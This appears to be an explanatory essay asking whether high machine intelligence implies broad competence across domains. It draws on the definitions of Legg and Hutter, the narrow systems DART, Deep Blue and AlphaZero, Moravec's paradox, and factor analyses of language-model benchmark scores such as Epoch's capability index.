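# Does intelligence imply broad competence across domains? Evidence from the uneven progress of machine capabilities

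## What the question means and what would count as evidence

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence assume that a machine far better than people at reasoning would also be far better at persuading, understanding and outmanoeuvring them. The broad-competence claim is that a system that is highly intelligent in some domains will be highly competent in nearly all of them. For example, if a machine could plan an army's supply lines or prove theorems better than any person alive, it could probably also talk the enemy's general into surrender.

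The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expect skills in different domains to arrive together. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubt this, as do the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). The two sides are often arguing about different things because the claim has at least four readings. An observation that would refute one reading can be consistent with another.

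### Four readings of the claim

One can read the claim as true by definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the definitions offered by psychologists and AI researchers into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula. An agent, which can be a program or a person, sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's score in that environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, with a ceiling of 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of those scores over every environment that a computer could describe:

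$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, E the set of all such environments, V the expected total reward, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the definition can't be used as a test, but it still ranks some machines clearly. Legg and Hutter place IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a trivial learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in one fairly complicated environment and very little anywhere else.

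On this reading, the claim is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. If the theorem-prover turned out to be bad at persuasion, it would count as less intelligent than it had seemed. A forecaster wants to know whether a machine that proves theorems will also score well elsewhere, and the definition doesn't settle that. Even a high overall score doesn't guarantee skill at persuasion. An environment that contains a human general takes an enormous program to describe, so it has very little weight in the sum, and a machine could score very close to the maximum without ever persuading a general.

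Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept roughly the same definition but reject the single total. They argue that equally defensible lists of tasks and weights will produce very different totals. They advise against concluding that a machine has broad ability because it scores high on an IQ test, or that it lacks broad ability because it makes one absurd mistake.

The claim becomes testable if it means that systems that score higher on one skill tend to score higher on another, whatever the cause. A researcher could check this by ranking many systems by mathematical ability, ranking them again by how often they change a listener's mind, and comparing the two rankings. Similar rankings would support the claim, and unrelated ones would count against it. When most test scores rise and fall together, statisticians call the shared dimension a general factor. But Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark scores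 are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that spans many years will show a high correlation even if systems of the same date have quite different strengths.

Transfer is the causal claim that training a model on one skill improves another skill it wasn't trained on. Testing this requires an experiment rather than a ranking. For example, a researcher could make two copies of a model, train only one on mathematics, and measure how persuasive each copy is. If the trained copy is more persuasive, there was transfer. Otherwise, the claim fails for that pair of skills, though perhaps not for other pairs.

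The fourth reading is acquisition, in which a system uses the skills it has to learn or build one it lacks. This is close to the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition, quoted by Legg and Hutter, of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Much of the public quarrel over general intelligence concerns this reading. In December 2025 LeCun called the concept "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). Hassabis argued that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that no brain has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction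 of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who has adapted to chess about as well as a human can, yet modern chess programs easily outplay him.

Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, since Hassabis is talking about what is possible without limits and LeCun about what is possible within them. Legg and Hutter note that with unlimited time, trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work, and that would take very little intelligence. So a test of acquisition needs a deadline and a budget. A machine that needed ten years of practice on generals to learn to persuade them could not use that skill in a war next spring. The test also needs a rule about outside help, because if engineers collect the data and design the lessons, they have supplied the skill. Evidence for acquisition would be a system that closes the gap mostly by its own efforts within the deadline. Repeated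 failure with a generous deadline and budget would be evidence against it.

### A developer who pays for every skill

An invented example shows how much these readings can differ. A developer builds a new model from scratch each year and pays for separate training in mathematics and in persuasion. Neither kind of training affects the other skill.

| Model | Spent on mathematics | Spent on persuasion | Mathematics score | Persuasion score |
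|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 45 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 | 70 | 65 |
| Year 4 | 8 | 0 | 90 | 5 |

Mathematics and persuasion scores are perfectly correlated over the first three years, so a forecaster could have predicted the persuasion scores from the mathematics scores and might have concluded that a good enough mathematician can persuade anyone. The correlation disappears in the fourth year, when the developer stops funding persuasion, because both scores had depended on the budget and there had been no transfer between the two skills.

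Transfer can also occur without a positive correlation. Suppose practice at mathematics helps persuasion a little, but every laboratory has a fixed budget, so those that spend more on mathematics training spend less on persuasion training. The two abilities may then be negatively correlated across laboratories despite the transfer. Acquisition without transfer is also possible, since a machine whose mathematical training did nothing for its persuasion might write a program that simulates stubborn listeners and then practise on them.

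Real developers do some of this buying. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the AI laboratories, some to teach models to navigate a web browser and others to teach them financial modeling in Excel. The AI researcher François Chollet had given the general reason for caution in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited built-in knowledge, can reach any level of skill at a known task without making the system more general. But the purchases are only weak evidence against transfer or acquisition. A laboratory might buy Excel lessons because its models would never learn the skill otherwise, or because they would learn it a year later and customers want it now.

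### Where a language model's skills come from

Most of the current argument is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To judge whether a model gained a skill without specific training, one has to know roughly how developers make these models. The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but can only continue a document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then went on about the governor of Florida, John McCain and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two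 sentences and stopped.

That further training is called post-training, and it pushes the model towards wanted behaviour. It usually begins with examples of questions and good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how its answers are scored. In mathematics and programming, the developer can use a verifiable reward, which the model gets when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with a known solution.

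Many other tasks have no such check. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A model could reply briskly that the user will be fine and should stop overthinking it, or it could offer sympathy and suggest one quick practice run. Neither reply is correct in the way a sum is. So people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences to train a separate model, called a reward model, that scores new answers by how much people would probably like them.

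A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, compares a reasoning model with a model that lacks this training, using a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without the training answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

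The two halves of the opening question fall on different sides of this divide. A computer can check a proof, and a simulation can count how many trucks reach the front, but there is no comparable way to score an attempt to talk a general into surrender. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) makes the same contrast between mathematics and code, where reinforcement learning works well, and creative writing or philosophy, where it works less well. The divide is not absolute, since an experimenter can ask listeners whether they changed their minds. But the training methods alone would lead us to expect more progress in mathematics than in persuasion, unless transfer or acquisition closes the gap.

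Pre-training makes the evidence harder to interpret. A base model's training text includes speeches, negotiations, advice columns and novels, so the model has seen a great deal of persuasion before anyone deliberately trains it to persuade. Lambert describes one view of post-training as elicitation, in which post-training draws out ability that the base model largely already has. For example, the developers of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, raised its average score on popular tests from 35 to 48 in the second version by changing only the post-training. Lambert thinks this view fits light post-training better than the heavy kind that leading developers now do. If a model persuades better after practice at mathematics, the practice may have taught it something about persuasion, or it may have drawn out ability the model already had from pre-training. The developer gets the improvement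 without extra work in both cases, but we would expect it in a model that had never read such text only if the practice itself taught persuasion.

Most of the measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and that some models have been trained on the questions. A high score is evidence of a skill, but it often overstates what the system can do in ordinary use.

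### Narrow, general and jagged systems

A narrow system performs clearly scoped tasks, and a general system performs a wide range of them, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives protein structure prediction as an example of narrow work. A narrow system can be extremely good at its task. Google DeepMind's scale of AI ability classes AlphaGo, its Go program, as narrow but rates it at the "virtuoso" level, equal to the top 1% of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five levels of generality to a choice between narrow and general. That seems better, since many systems now fall somewhere in between.

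Jaggedness is a profile of strengths and weaknesses much more uneven than the human one. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, traces the word to a 2023 study of AI's "jagged technological frontier" and to the researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 phrase "jagged intelligence". People are uneven too, so the comparison has to be with the human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. They cap each result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme strength can't outweigh everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks.

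They worked through an example with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in mathematics, where humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below, which gives it an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tests, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and had a lower index of 0.91. These numbers only illustrate the method, because two tasks are far too few to describe a model and the comparison groups differ (experts for the mathematics, people in general for the puzzles).

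Gemini 3 Pro is still jagged by this measure, yet it beats the human average on both tests. A machine could be vastly better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at persuasion, which would make it both jagged and broadly competent. Jaggedness counts against the broad-competence claim only when the machine's weakest abilities fall below what one would call highly competent.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how fast it would be. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave an early argument for a fast takeoff, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He assumed a first machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". But the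 argument requires only skill at designing machines, so a machine with that skill could in principle start the process while still being very bad at other activities, such as talking to generals.

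## Chess programs and logistics planners: skill that stayed in one domain

In the winter of 1990–91, US transport planners moving an army to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War began using a program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool). DART helped plan supply lines and could do nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero were much stronger at their own tasks, but their skill didn't extend beyond those tasks either.

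### DART and the move to Saudi Arabia

A military deployment plan is mostly a long list. Each entry describes a unit or a load, the ports it will pass through, and the earliest and latest dates it should arrive. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that a medium-sized plan had about 7,000 entries and a large one 40,000. Planners had to work out whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time. With the older software, writing or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

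DART tested plans with two simulators. One, RAPIDSIM, normally sorted the entries by latest allowed arrival date and worked down the list. For a load going by sea, it compared the fastest free ship with any part-loaded ships heading for the right port. It put as much cargo as possible on the ship that would arrive soonest, then did the same with the rest. The other simulator had a rule for when a ship should stop waiting for more cargo. In one example, a ship sails on the first day only if it is at least 98% full, on the third day if it is 75% full, and after the tenth day with any cargo on board. Planners could see from the results which loads would be late, change a port or a date, and run the simulation again. Berliner and colleagues say that this cycle had often taken days and now took minutes.

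Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI, but they say it checked plans that people had written. Much of the gain in speed probably came from modern workstations, a better database and a graphical interface, which the older systems lacked. Few skills are closer to checking a plan than writing one, yet DART still had no working plan generator in December 1992. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN, one of DART's contractors, says that the next demonstration in the research programme used a separate system, SOCAP, to generate plans.

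DART is best known for the claim that it repaid everything DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had ever spent on AI. An early source, the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), says in its summary that DART "reportedly" more than offset 30 years of the agency's AI funding, but gives no calculation. Two years later, *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), the introduction to a volume of the programme's own research, dropped the "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government investment in AI research. By the Commerce Department's figures, the Defense Department alone spent about $125 million a year on AI research from 1989 to 1994, or some $750 million in total. DART may have saved that much, but neither source shows how. Even if it did, the savings would show how valuable transport planning is in a war, not whether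 DART could do anything else.

A more recent airlift planner, ARTIV, is divided in the same way. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it uses mathematical optimisation to choose the best combination of planes, crews, routes and bases. A separate part uses game theory and military intelligence data to guess what an intelligent adversary might do. The designers had to build that part and supply its data, because being good at routing aircraft doesn't give a program any information about an enemy's goals.

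### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in 1997. It combined a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which gives each position it reaches a number for how good it looks. In simplified form, the evaluation is a weighted sum:

$$E(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_n f_n(s)$$

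Here s is a position, each f measures one feature of it, such as the safety of the king, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Deep Blue's builders took features from chess books and added others to address known weaknesses of chess computers. They tuned the function largely by hand.

Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to B lead to positions worth +1 and +2 to the program. A good opponent will choose the +1 reply, so B is worth +1. The program then examines A, and the first reply leads to −1. It can reject A without examining the second reply, because A can't be worth more than −1 against a good opponent. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

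Deep Blue's builders put the move rules and the evaluation function directly into the circuits of special chess chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). The machine had 480 chips but averaged only about 200 million positions a second in total, because it is hard to keep so many chips busy on one search. The version that had lost to Kasparov 4–2 a year earlier examined 50 to 100 million a second (HackerNoon, *Machines That Play (Deep Blue)*).

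Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second. Deep Blue therefore examined a hundred million times as many positions, and it won by a single point. Kasparov must have been doing something very different. When a person plays superb chess, we may reasonably guess that they have a good memory and learn quickly, and that these abilities would help them elsewhere. Deep Blue reached the same level without needing either ability, so its chess gives us no reason to guess that it would be competent in other domains.

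### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody could find good enough rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applied the same idea to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

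AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a prediction v of who will win. A tree search uses both to explore the most promising lines. The search usually ends up with better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make the following quantity smaller:

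$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third discourages extreme values of θ. A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero started from random play and became strong enough to win 28 games and draw 72 in a hundred-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

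The method is very general. *Learning to Play* estimates that chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions and shogi about 10<sup>71</sup>, and the same design handled both. AlphaZero also played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, although its developers gave up an advantage that works only in Go, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

But no single trained system could play all three games. The developers started a new network for each game and trained it on that game alone, so "AlphaZero" refers to both a method and three separate players. It looks like a machine whose skills rise together only if we count the method as the system, because each trained network has one skill. Chollet's warning about unlimited training data fits this case well, since self-play can produce as many practice games as the developer's computing power allows.

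### Why the skill could not move

The trained chess network can't take a Go position as input, because its input is an 8-by-8 board with chess pieces, and a Go board has 19 lines each way and only black and white stones. The output doesn't fit either, because the network has 4,672 slots for chess moves, and Go needs 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. An engineer could replace the input and output layers, but much of the rest of the network concerns things like pinned bishops and exposed kings, which don't exist in Go. The network also learned to predict checkmates and draws, whereas a Go player wins by surrounding more territory.

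Persuasion is further away still. In each system, the designers had fixed what the program could represent, what it could do and what counted as success:

| System | What it can represent | What it can do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Loads, ports, dates, ships, aircraft | Assign loads to ships and aircraft | Loads arrive on time |
| Deep Blue | Chess positions | Choose a legal chess move | Checkmate, or a high evaluation |
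| AlphaZero, one network per game | Positions in that game | Choose a legal move in that game | Winning that game |

A DART user could mark the Suez Canal as open or closed, and the simulated ships would sail accordingly. A planner who feared that Egypt might close the canal could use DART to find out how late the tanks would arrive. DART could not help persuade Egypt to keep the canal open, because it had no representation of governments or their motives and no way to send them a message. A faster computer would have produced the same kind of schedule sooner, but it would not have given DART these abilities.

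AlphaZero's trained networks can't persuade people. To learn persuasion, its training method would need a score for each attempt, which is missing, and a simulator to practise in. The rules of chess serve as a simulator because they determine the exact result of each move. No comparable rules predict how a general would respond to an argument, and a real general wouldn't take part in millions of practice conversations. When Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, it added a language model trained on messages between human players.

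AlphaZero is weaker evidence about transfer than it may seem, because its developers did not test whether a network trained on chess would learn shogi faster than a new one. It might have, since the games have a lot in common. The design ruled out using one game's skill directly in another, but some of the learning might have carried over with an engineer's help.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already do well at intelligence tests and checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, challenged the earlier expectation that a machine able to play grandmaster chess would easily handle ordinary life.

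Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection built elaborate machinery into our ancestors' brains for seeing, moving and surviving. We use it without effort or awareness, so these tasks seem simple. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still rather bad at it. It feels hard because we lack good machinery for it, not necessarily because it requires a lot of computation. If Moravec was right, machines should surpass people first at recent skills such as chess and algebra, and lag at old ones, which might include reading a face or sensing that someone is about to lose their temper.

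The idea that evolutionarily older skills are harder for machines seems right as a description of AI in the 1980s, but it is doubtful as a law. Go is as recent and abstract as chess, yet machines took 19 years longer to beat its champions. Vision is ancient, but programs became good at recognising objects in photographs during the 2010s, once researchers had large collections of labelled images and enough computing power. Data and a clear way to score answers seem to explain these cases better than evolutionary age does.

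The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more basic objection, that Moravec's paradox reflects which problems researchers chose to study. Suppose that half of 100 tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, with no relation between the two. About 25 will be easy for both, 25 hard for both, and 50 easy for one and hard for the other. Researchers have little reason to study the first group, which is already solved, or the second, which looks hopeless. If they study only the remaining 50, they will see an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty that doesn't exist in the full 100. I think this is a strong objection to using the paradox for forecasts, because nobody has drawn up a fair list of all tasks and checked. It doesn't change the narrower point that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but had no ability to move the pieces physically.

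### How far this bears on language models

These three systems refute the claim that very high skill at any one thing brings other skills. Few people now hold that view, and a defender of the broad-competence claim can reply that it was always about systems that are intelligent in several domains. DART, Deep Blue and each AlphaZero network had only one.

Today's language models also lack the barrier that kept those skills in one domain. A proof, a shipping schedule and a letter to an enemy general are all text, so a single model can read and write all three, and its training data contains many examples of each. With this shared format, practice at proofs could improve the letter. Deep Blue provides no evidence about whether this happens, because it could only play chess.

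## Benchmark scores: how far abilities rise together

Unlike Deep Blue, which could take only one kind of test, a language model can take almost any written test, and researchers have published thousands of scores. These scores are relevant to the reading of the broad-competence claim on which skills are correlated. They show that a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most others too, and that this pattern is stronger among models than among people, but they provide much less evidence about why.

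### The general factor in people

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, or g, influenced all the scores. Later researchers have confirmed the correlations many times. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means each score perfectly predicts the other. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance (a measure of spread) in people's scores. Researchers have found similar factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

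A correlation of 0.5 supports a much weaker forecast than the broad-competence claim needs. Suppose someone is four standard deviations above average at mathematics, as about one person in 30,000 is. The best guess for their score on another test is half as far above average, or two standard deviations. If persuasion correlated with mathematics as strongly as a typical mental test does, the best mathematician in a town of 30,000 would on average be about as persuasive as the best of thirty people picked at random.

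The cause of the general factor in people is also unclear. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the mental capacity that might produce it, which is a theory. Godfrey Thomson objected as early as 1916 that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. If each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate. According to a more recent theory, abilities help each other grow during childhood, so the pattern could come from transfer between skills rather than from a general ability. For example, a child who reads well learns more history, which enlarges the child's vocabulary.

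### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

The usual way to measure how far scores rise together is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The researcher then chooses a weight for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and adds up each model's weighted scores to get one number per model. The first principal component is the set of weights that makes these numbers vary most across models. If scores on all the tests rise and fall together, the weights are positive and roughly equal, and the component is close to a plain average. To find the second component, the researcher repeats the search among weightings that produce numbers uncorrelated with those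 from the first.

Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so a battery of K tests has a total variance of K. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of that total is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

When every pair of tests in a battery of a hundred has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains about 50% of the variance. With five such tests it explains 60%, and even with five unrelated tests it explains 20%. A general factor therefore looks stronger in a short battery of tests than in a long one.

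### The same analysis on language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 early models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found mostly positive correlations but needed three factors to describe them: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (plain text prediction). Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor among 591 models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, as did Krakauer among the 19 models with scores on all five of his core tests.

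| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical figures | Varies | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |
| 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | 82% for three factors together |
| 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| 156 models | 10 | – | 75% |
| 19 models | 5 | 0.82 (on a wider set of eight tests) | 90% |

The 90% in the last row is less extreme than it looks because the battery is so short. A fairer comparison is with five human tests, which would give about 60%. Ilić and Gignac suggest two more reasons why the figures for models may be inflated. The tests they used were similar to each other, and none measured spatial ability. Models also don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which reduces the effect of chance on their scores. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63,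 which is still higher than in people.

Epoch AI, a research group, relies on this pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now combines Epoch AI's selection of 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the core of the method in one equation:

$$\text{predicted score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

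C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, and one two units more capable 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing the real scores. Researchers can compare two models that took different tests, even models released years apart, as long as other models link them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

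The equation treats each model as having only one ability, expressed as a single number. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how much the simplest assumption could explain. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the number accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It also predicts a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete, based on how long people need for it. It accounts for 85% of the variation in that measure on a logarithmic scale.

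Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component explained about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights on this component, even tests as different as graduate-level science questions (0.30) and repairs to real software (0.23). In a separate comparison, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If mathematics and coding depended on largely separate abilities, the gap should be much larger. Some of these correlations are based on only five models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

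This evidence comes mostly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head contests, since its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A forecaster can conclude that a model good at mathematics is probably good at code too. The scores provide very little evidence about whether it could persuade a general to surrender, although researchers have also found a general factor within strategic games.

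### Later models and larger models

Krakauer estimated how much of the correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. His five tests covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For each test he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date, and date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance. He then replaced each score with its distance above or below the line, which shows whether a model scored well for its release date.

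After this correction, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which matches the result of the formula above. So progress over time explains part of the general factor but not most of it. When two models are the same age, the one that scores higher on one test still tends to score higher on the other four.

Model size is another shared cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in model scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Larger models predict text better and improve at many tasks. Ilić and Gignac had found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its parameter count. Kearns points out that human test scores have no equivalent of parameter count, which developers can increase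 by training a larger model.

A defender of the broad-competence claim could welcome this explanation, since abilities do rise together if enlarging a network improves its mathematics, law and history. That reply is fair as long as developers make progress by enlarging models, but it gives no reason to expect better persuasion when the progress comes from extra training on mathematics with a verifiable reward.

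Krakauer thinks the general factor has already weakened for this reason. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when laboratories mostly took the same approach of training larger models on more data, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five tests. Among those released from April to September 2024, it explained 77%, a drop he attributes to laboratories starting to specialise. But each group contained only seven models, so one or two unusual releases could account for much of the difference. He had suitable scores for four of the reasoning models that followed, and treated that result as purely descriptive.

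### What remains after the general factor

Epoch's analysis also found a smaller second component. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through a long job on a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

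Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that different abilities require separate effort from developers.

Part of this profile has weakened in more recent scores. *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch AI recalculates a model's capability from its mathematics or software benchmarks alone. The results use the same scale as the general index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as expected of a model with 160 overall. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still scored higher for software than on the general index, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point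 of their general scores. Anthropic may have trained the models more on mathematics, or practice at coding may eventually have helped, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from his five-test table and correlating what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (+0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (+0.53). School arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another.

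Much of this opposition comes from the subtraction itself. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five tests, so taking it away leaves the differences between a model's scores and its own average. Those differences have to add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average in science must be below it somewhere else, even if learning science cost it nothing. For five quantities with a variance of 1 that always add up to zero, the average correlation r̄ between pairs follows from the variance of their sum:

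$$5 + 20\,\bar r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

The 5 is the sum of the five variances, and the 20 comes from counting each of the ten pairs twice. The average in Krakauer's data was −0.24, almost exactly what the arithmetic requires.

The way the tests pair up could still be meaningful, since the arithmetic doesn't determine which tests go together. Krakauer checked for a real second factor by shuffling each column of the table thousands of times and comparing the results with the original. The second component failed this check, but it could hardly have passed. The variances of the five components must add up to 5, and the first accounted for 4.5. That left 0.5 for the other four together, while the second needed about 1.5 to pass. The results from these five tests therefore don't settle whether there is a second ability.

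Burnell and colleagues found a clearer case of two abilities moving in opposite directions. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on their reasoning factor (a correlation of +0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense, because training a model to answer questions makes it less suited to continuing a text. But the 29 models also differed in other ways, so these correlations don't establish that the training caused either difference.

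### One deep ability or many separate purchases

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all the work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

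A shared ability and separate training for each skill can produce the same test scores, so scores alone can't tell them apart. Suppose three models take tests in mathematics, coding and persuasion. In the deep world, the models have 1, 2 and 3 units of a shared ability. In the contingent world, there is no shared ability, and developers have given the first model 1 unit of separate training in each skill, the second 2 and the third 3.

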